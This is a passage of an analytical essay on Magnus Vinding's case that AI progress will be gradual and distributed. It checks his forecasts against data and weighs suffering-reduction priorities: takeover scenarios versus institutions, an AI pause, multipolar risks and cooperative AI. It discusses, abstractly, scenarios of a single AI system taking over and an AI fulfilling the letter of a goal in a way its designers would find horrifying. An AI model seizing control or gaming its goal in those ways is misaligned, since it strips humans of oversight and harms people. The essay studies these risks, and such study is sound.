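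Thorstad's own semiconductor example gives a high value of *r*. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity. Diminishing returns as strong as Thorstad describes are compatible with runaway progress if machines can do all of the research. However, this figure doesn't apply directly to AI software, and a real chip industry also needs factories and physical experiments.

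*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, argues that the number of AI researchers could grow extremely quickly. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability had been falling about tenfold a year since 2022, while the hardware for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 each year. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If 25 times as many researchers shared 2.5 times as much hardware, each would have a tenth as much to work with. So Vinding's bottleneck argument also applies within AI research, although better experiments could offset some of the shortage.

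An explosion could also start in industry, if robots built the factories and power plants needed to make more robots. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed the researcher Damon Binder about this possibility in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. A reader who reposted the interview thought Binder had shown that such an explosion is possible, but very little about how likely it is.

Some researchers expect explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast interview, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject an intelligence explosion but expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, or grow by 41 to 100 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster science, but doubts that GDP can explode, because producing 30 times as much would take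 more of the resources we now use than the world has. Fast progress in AI would therefore be weak evidence against Vinding's economic forecast, and slow economic growth is weak evidence that AI will progress slowly.

### How Vinding's forecasts have fared

In March 2023 Vinding added an appendix on AI progress to the essay on the two models, and he updated it until September 2024. The appendix contains several forecasts that readers can now check.

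Vinding argued that the cost of computing power would force its growth to slow. He cited an extrapolation by Lohn and Musser, who found that if the largest AI models kept growing at their average rate since about 2012, training one would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by about 2026. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that US or world GDP would more than double by 2027 and so make the old trend affordable. He was right, as no company has spent anything like US GDP on a model and GDP is nowhere near doubling.

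The appendix also described two technical bottlenecks. The computing power used to train large language models had been growing about 750-fold every two years, but memory capacity and bandwidth had been growing only 1.4- to 2-fold. AI developers seemed likely to use up nearly all high-quality written text before 2026. Vinding thought each of these limits, like the cost of computing, was an independent reason to expect the relative growth of AI capabilities to slow within a few years. He allowed that engineers might get around the memory problem and that AI might generate good training data.

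The expected slowdown in capabilities had not appeared by 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) tested AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. This length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes for the best model tested. Vinding never defined "relative growth" exactly, but by this measure it was still strong two years after the forecast.

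If that trend continued, AI would take four to five years to go from 50-minute tasks to tasks that take a person a month of work. That would be much faster than the slow replacement of people that Model 2 predicts. But the study covers only computer work, so it is not evidence about robots, mines or power plants.

The economic evidence is much more favorable to Vinding. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy grew 3.3 percent in 2024 and projected growth of 3.2 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2026, close to the average of the 2010s.

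However, GDP is slow to reflect what AI can do. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so a large effect on output could take several years to appear. Spending on data centres also adds to GDP before anyone uses the AI they run, so faster growth would not necessarily come from AI making people more productive.

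## What follows for governance, cooperation and reducing suffering?

Someone who agrees with Vinding that progress will probably be gradual and distributed could still decide to work mainly on scenarios in which one system suddenly takes over. Such a takeover might leave no second chance, and anyone who had shaped the winning system's goals would have shaped the whole future. Because that effect would be so large, this work could have a higher expected value than work with a modest effect on a more likely scenario.

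### When do unlikely scenarios deserve priority?

Vinding replies that lock-in can also happen slowly and that people could easily pick the wrong system to influence. Slow scenarios also give people more time to find out what a law or a safety method does, which may make accidental harm less likely.

An example shows how much depends on the numbers, which are illustrative and don't come from Vinding. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one system takes over and a 90 percent chance that power stays distributed. A year of work would prevent 20 units of suffering if it reached the system that takes over. A year spent on better institutions would prevent 1 unit if power stayed distributed. Each kind of work achieves nothing in the other scenario.

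| Work aimed at the winning system | Its expected benefit | Expected benefit of work on institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach the right system | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 60 percent chance of reaching it | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 25 percent chance of reaching it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 percent chance of reaching it, then a one in five chance of doing equally large harm instead of good | 0.72 | 0.9 |

Ignoring accidental harm, work on the winning system is better when *pqa > (1 − p)b*. Here *p* is the probability of a takeover, *q* is the chance of reaching the right system, and *a* and *b* are the benefits of the two kinds of work when they succeed. With the numbers above, the two kinds of work are equally good when *q* is 45 percent. If *p* were 1 percent, which is higher than Hanson's estimate for a lone takeover, *a* would have to be more than 99 times *b* even if *q* were 100 percent.

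Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so high stakes don't settle the question for either side. Vinding also disputes that *a* must be much larger than *b*, because institutions and widely shared values can affect many agents at once.

The winner is easier to guess now than when Vinding wrote this in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a language model took over in the next few years, its developer would probably be one of a few well-known companies. But companies replace their models every few months, a government might take over their projects, and the most dangerous system could be of a kind nobody sells yet. Dividing safety work among three companies doesn't help much if each gets only a third of it. It helps if all three adopt the same safety method, whether by choice or by law. So Vinding's reply is weaker than it was, but the best way to overcome it closely resembles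 the work on norms and institutions that Vinding recommends.

### Institutions, values and flexible resources

Vinding wants people to pay comparatively less attention to individual AI systems and more to the conditions under which many actors build and use them. These conditions include laws, moral norms, diplomatic relations, collective knowledge and political institutions, both general ones and those that regulate AI. They affect how actors cooperate, no matter which actors later become powerful.

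Vinding imagines that people working on long-term AI outcomes now split their attention 80/20 in favour of Model 1, and says the ideal might be 60/40. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey. The shift would double the attention given to Model 2, while Model 1 would still get the larger share. One can therefore believe that fast scenarios deserve more work in total and still think the next researcher should study slow ones.

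Vinding also worries that people's priorities distort their beliefs. People who have decided to plan for one scenario have less reason to examine how likely it is. Psychologists have found that people making decisions often ignore a less plausible hypothesis entirely, even after admitting that it deserves considerable weight. This could also happen to people who prefer Model 2.

Some of the new attention would go to research on how lock-in could happen when growth is distributed. An example, not from Vinding, is an industry that uses digital workers that can suffer. If thousands of firms came to depend on these workers, and governments came to depend on the firms' taxes, banning the use of such workers might become politically impossible, even if no dictator had planned it.

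In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding describes one fairly easy way to change norms. People often keep an opinion to themselves because they don't know that others share it. Most young men in Saudi Arabia, for example, privately supported women working but wouldn't say so until they learned that most other young men agreed. Vinding thinks the same is true of concern for animals. In a 2017 survey in the United States, more than 60 percent of people agreed that factory farming is one of the most important social issues in the world. Publicising such results could make people more willing to speak up and show politicians that voters care. But agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice, and many of those people presumably still buy factory-farmed meat, so their support may be rather shallow.

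In a related essay, Vinding argues that abolishing suffering with biotechnology, a project proposed by the philosopher David Pearce, should not be a main priority. Vinding thinks humanity's lack of willingness to use such technology is a bigger obstacle than the technology itself. The essay also compares expected suffering to taxable income, arguing that someone who wants to reduce suffering should focus on the worst futures, just as a government that wants to maximize revenue should focus on the richest people. Vinding expects those futures to result mostly from bad social and political dynamics.

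The tax comparison uses the same reasoning as the argument for prioritising fast takeovers. Vinding evidently accepts that very bad outcomes can deserve more attention than their probability alone warrants. He and proponents of that argument disagree about which scenarios contain the worst outcomes and what people can do about them.

Vinding also recommends building flexible resources, such as a larger movement and money that people can spend later, when they know more. The value of this advice depends heavily on how much time is left. *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, an essay addressed to suffering-focused readers, considers how to spend the next 100 million seconds before a "discontinuity". If the discontinuity comes that soon, money saved for 2040 would be useless unless it could still influence what happened afterwards. Someone unsure about timing has reason to keep some resources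 in reserve and use others now.

### Are values easier to influence than technology?

In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding gives another argument for working on values and institutions. In an "optimized future", the most important technologies are practically as good as physics allows. Vinding thinks such futures are perhaps more than 10 percent likely. If current growth rates continued, computing power could reach its physical limits within about 250 years.

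Agents with very different goals would all want faster computers and stronger materials, so they might end up with much the same technology. They could still use it very differently. Faster technological progress would then mainly bring civilisation to the same end point sooner, while better values and institutions could change what happens once it gets there.

This argument works only if values can be influenced now and will persist later. If competition keeps reshaping them for centuries, the effects of today's work could disappear. Vinding acknowledges that values and institutions face competitive pressure, but expects it to be weaker than the pressure towards better technology. In support, Vinding points out that computing power has risen steadily for decades while values have moved in no clear direction. This is some evidence that values aren't heading towards a fixed end point, but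 it doesn't show that anyone can steer them.

The order in which technologies arrive could matter too, even if the end point is fixed. If one government gets excellent surveillance tools before its citizens have secure ways to communicate, it might gain enough power to decide which values survive.

### Would an AI pause reduce suffering?

Advocates of an AI pause want to halt the development of more capable systems until safety research and governance catch up. Vinding doesn't oppose a pause and thinks someone could reasonably conclude it is worth doing. But he finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and considers most advocates quite overconfident.

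A pause could come too early and make people less willing to accept another one later. It could also push development towards less cooperative states, or exempt military projects. Vinding thinks other work is more promising, such as getting people to give s-risks higher priority. Another option is worst-case AI safety, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing astronomical suffering even if other safety measures fail.

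Vinding also objects to the common assumption that a future is good if humans stay in control and bad if they don't. Tomasik gives human control only a 52 percent chance of being better, and his estimate doesn't cover how large the difference would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an s-risk research organisation, gave the question of whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering the top priority score of 10 out of 10 in its *Open Research Questions*. It has since marked that list as out of date.

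It is hard to tell whether a future guided by human values would contain more or less suffering than one run by an indifferent machine. People would probably prevent some suffering that the machine would ignore, but they also run factory farms, and some people are cruel. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve its moral blind spots and even lock them in. A future guided by human values might also contain far more minds than one run by a machine with no interest in them, and so more beings that could suffer. But an uncontrolled AI might create suffering minds because they were useful for some task.

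Vinding's own reasoning gives advocates of a pause a strong reply. If slow scenarios are better because they leave more time to understand problems and avoid accidents, that is a reason to slow AI down. If human-controlled futures are dangerous because of bad values and institutions, a pause would give people time to improve those values and institutions before gaining much greater power. Advocates also argue that without a pause, researchers may not be able to make advanced AI safe in time. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions several reasons for delaying a pause, including the idea that a later one would be more useful because more advanced AI could help with safety research.

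This reply works best for a long international pause that governments can enforce. Values usually change slowly, so a six-month pause would achieve little. If companies kept building data centres during a pause, progress could be faster afterwards than it was before. A long pause might also require governments to control who can use large amounts of computing power, and a government could abuse that control. Vinding's doubts about realistic pauses are therefore reasonable. But Vinding doesn't examine the question in detail, and better values and institutions are hard to achieve too.

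### Would many powers be better than one?

If distributed progress of the kind Vinding forecasts led to a multipolar world, the worst outcomes could become either less or more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes s-risks by whether the suffering is a by-product of some large-scale goal, the result of intentional harm by powerful agents, or the result of natural processes in which no agent intervenes.

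A world with several powers is probably better protected against intentional harm than a world controlled by a single ruler. Other states could put pressure on a cruel ruler, accept refugees or keep the ruler from expanding.

By-products are different because competition can spread a harmful practice that most actors dislike. If one power uses digital workers that suffer but are cheaper than the alternatives, its rivals may have to do the same or fall behind. Each might prefer that nobody used such workers, but any power that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. To stop, they would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it.

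Threats are another danger. Suppose one power cares a great deal about suffering and a rival doesn't. The rival could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets more territory. If the first power refuses, the rival may carry out the threat to make its next one credible. The suffering would then happen because the first power cared about preventing it. A power without rivals would never face such threats.

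In *JordanStone's quick takes*, Stone imagines a galaxy with thousands of independent colonies. Stone thinks it is nearly certain that at least one would create trillions of suffering digital minds, if such minds are possible. For example, if each of 5,000 colonies has an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is *1 − 0.999^5000*, or about 99.3 percent.

But the expected number of such colonies is only five. If a single ruler governed all 5,000 and had a 0.1 percent chance of creating suffering in all of them at once, the expected number would also be five, although having many powers would make at least some suffering almost certain. Treaties, trade, threats and wars among the powers could raise or lower the chance for each colony, and that determines which arrangement is worse in expectation. Stone doubts that any government could prevent such suffering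 across a whole galaxy, given the distances and communication delays.

How well the powers cooperate may therefore matter more than how many there are. Researchers on cooperative AI study how AI systems with different goals can negotiate, make credible promises and avoid destructive conflict. Aligning each system with its owner isn't enough, since two aligned systems could still start a war that neither owner wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends stable political institutions that make compromise easier, which is close to Vinding's programme.

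Vinding leaves open whether fewer or more technologically optimized civilisations would be better for avoiding large conflicts or reducing suffering. He speculates that if the best possible technology is much the same everywhere, a young civilisation could eventually compete with a much older one. The older civilisation might then want to learn from the younger one and later halt its development permanently before it became a threat, so equal technology would not guarantee peace.

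### Acting despite deep uncertainty

*Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* (2026), an unsigned paper from the Center for Reducing Suffering, where Vinding works, sets out arguments for and against making AI a top priority. It warns that a multipolar AI world could be just as dangerous as one ruled by a single AI. Its reasons for doubt include that AI already gets a lot of attention and that technical alignment could backfire. People can misuse an AI they control, and an AI might fulfil the letter of a goal in a way its designers would find horrifying.

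The Center suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything. It favours research on neglected topics, such as artificial suffering and cooperative AI, and building a field of suffering-focused AI governance. People in this field would study whether policies proposed for other reasons, such as national security, would also reduce suffering, and how to change those that wouldn't. For example, a rule requiring companies to test whether their models can help people make weapons might do nothing for AI systems that can suffer.

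Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering applies the same approach to animals in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*. Stewart thinks that laws, policies and norms can help protect animals, but that people will also have to work out what goals AI systems should have and how to control those goals. In late 2026 the Center's *Essay contest* invited essays on how space expansion could affect future suffering. The Center also planned to hire one or two researchers on AI or space governance, so this work is still at an early stage.

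All these recommendations assume that people can predict, at least roughly, whether their actions will reduce suffering. Some philosophers argue that nobody has any idea which actions make the long-term future better or worse. Vinding isn't convinced, but in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025) he asks what would follow if they were right.

Suppose someone gives 95 percent weight to a view on which all consequences count equally, however distant, and 5 percent to a view that counts only consequences people can realistically assess. They can act on the second view despite its small weight, but only if the first gives no guidance at all. If the first view supported a different action even slightly, its much greater weight might override the second.

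Vinding (2025) adds an argument from virtue, which doesn't depend on predicting long-term consequences. A general who could stop soldiers from torturing people should do so, because a compassionate person would, even without knowing what will happen centuries later. This is a good reason to relieve plainly visible suffering. It is less useful for choosing between, for example, an AI pause and better political institutions, since a compassionate person could support either.

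Limiting concern to foreseeable consequences would also weaken one of Vinding's arguments for giving slow scenarios more attention. In one of his toy models, 99 percent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. If slow growth delayed expansion into space by a few hundred years, the delay would be trivial over cosmic time but would take up a large part of those 700 years.
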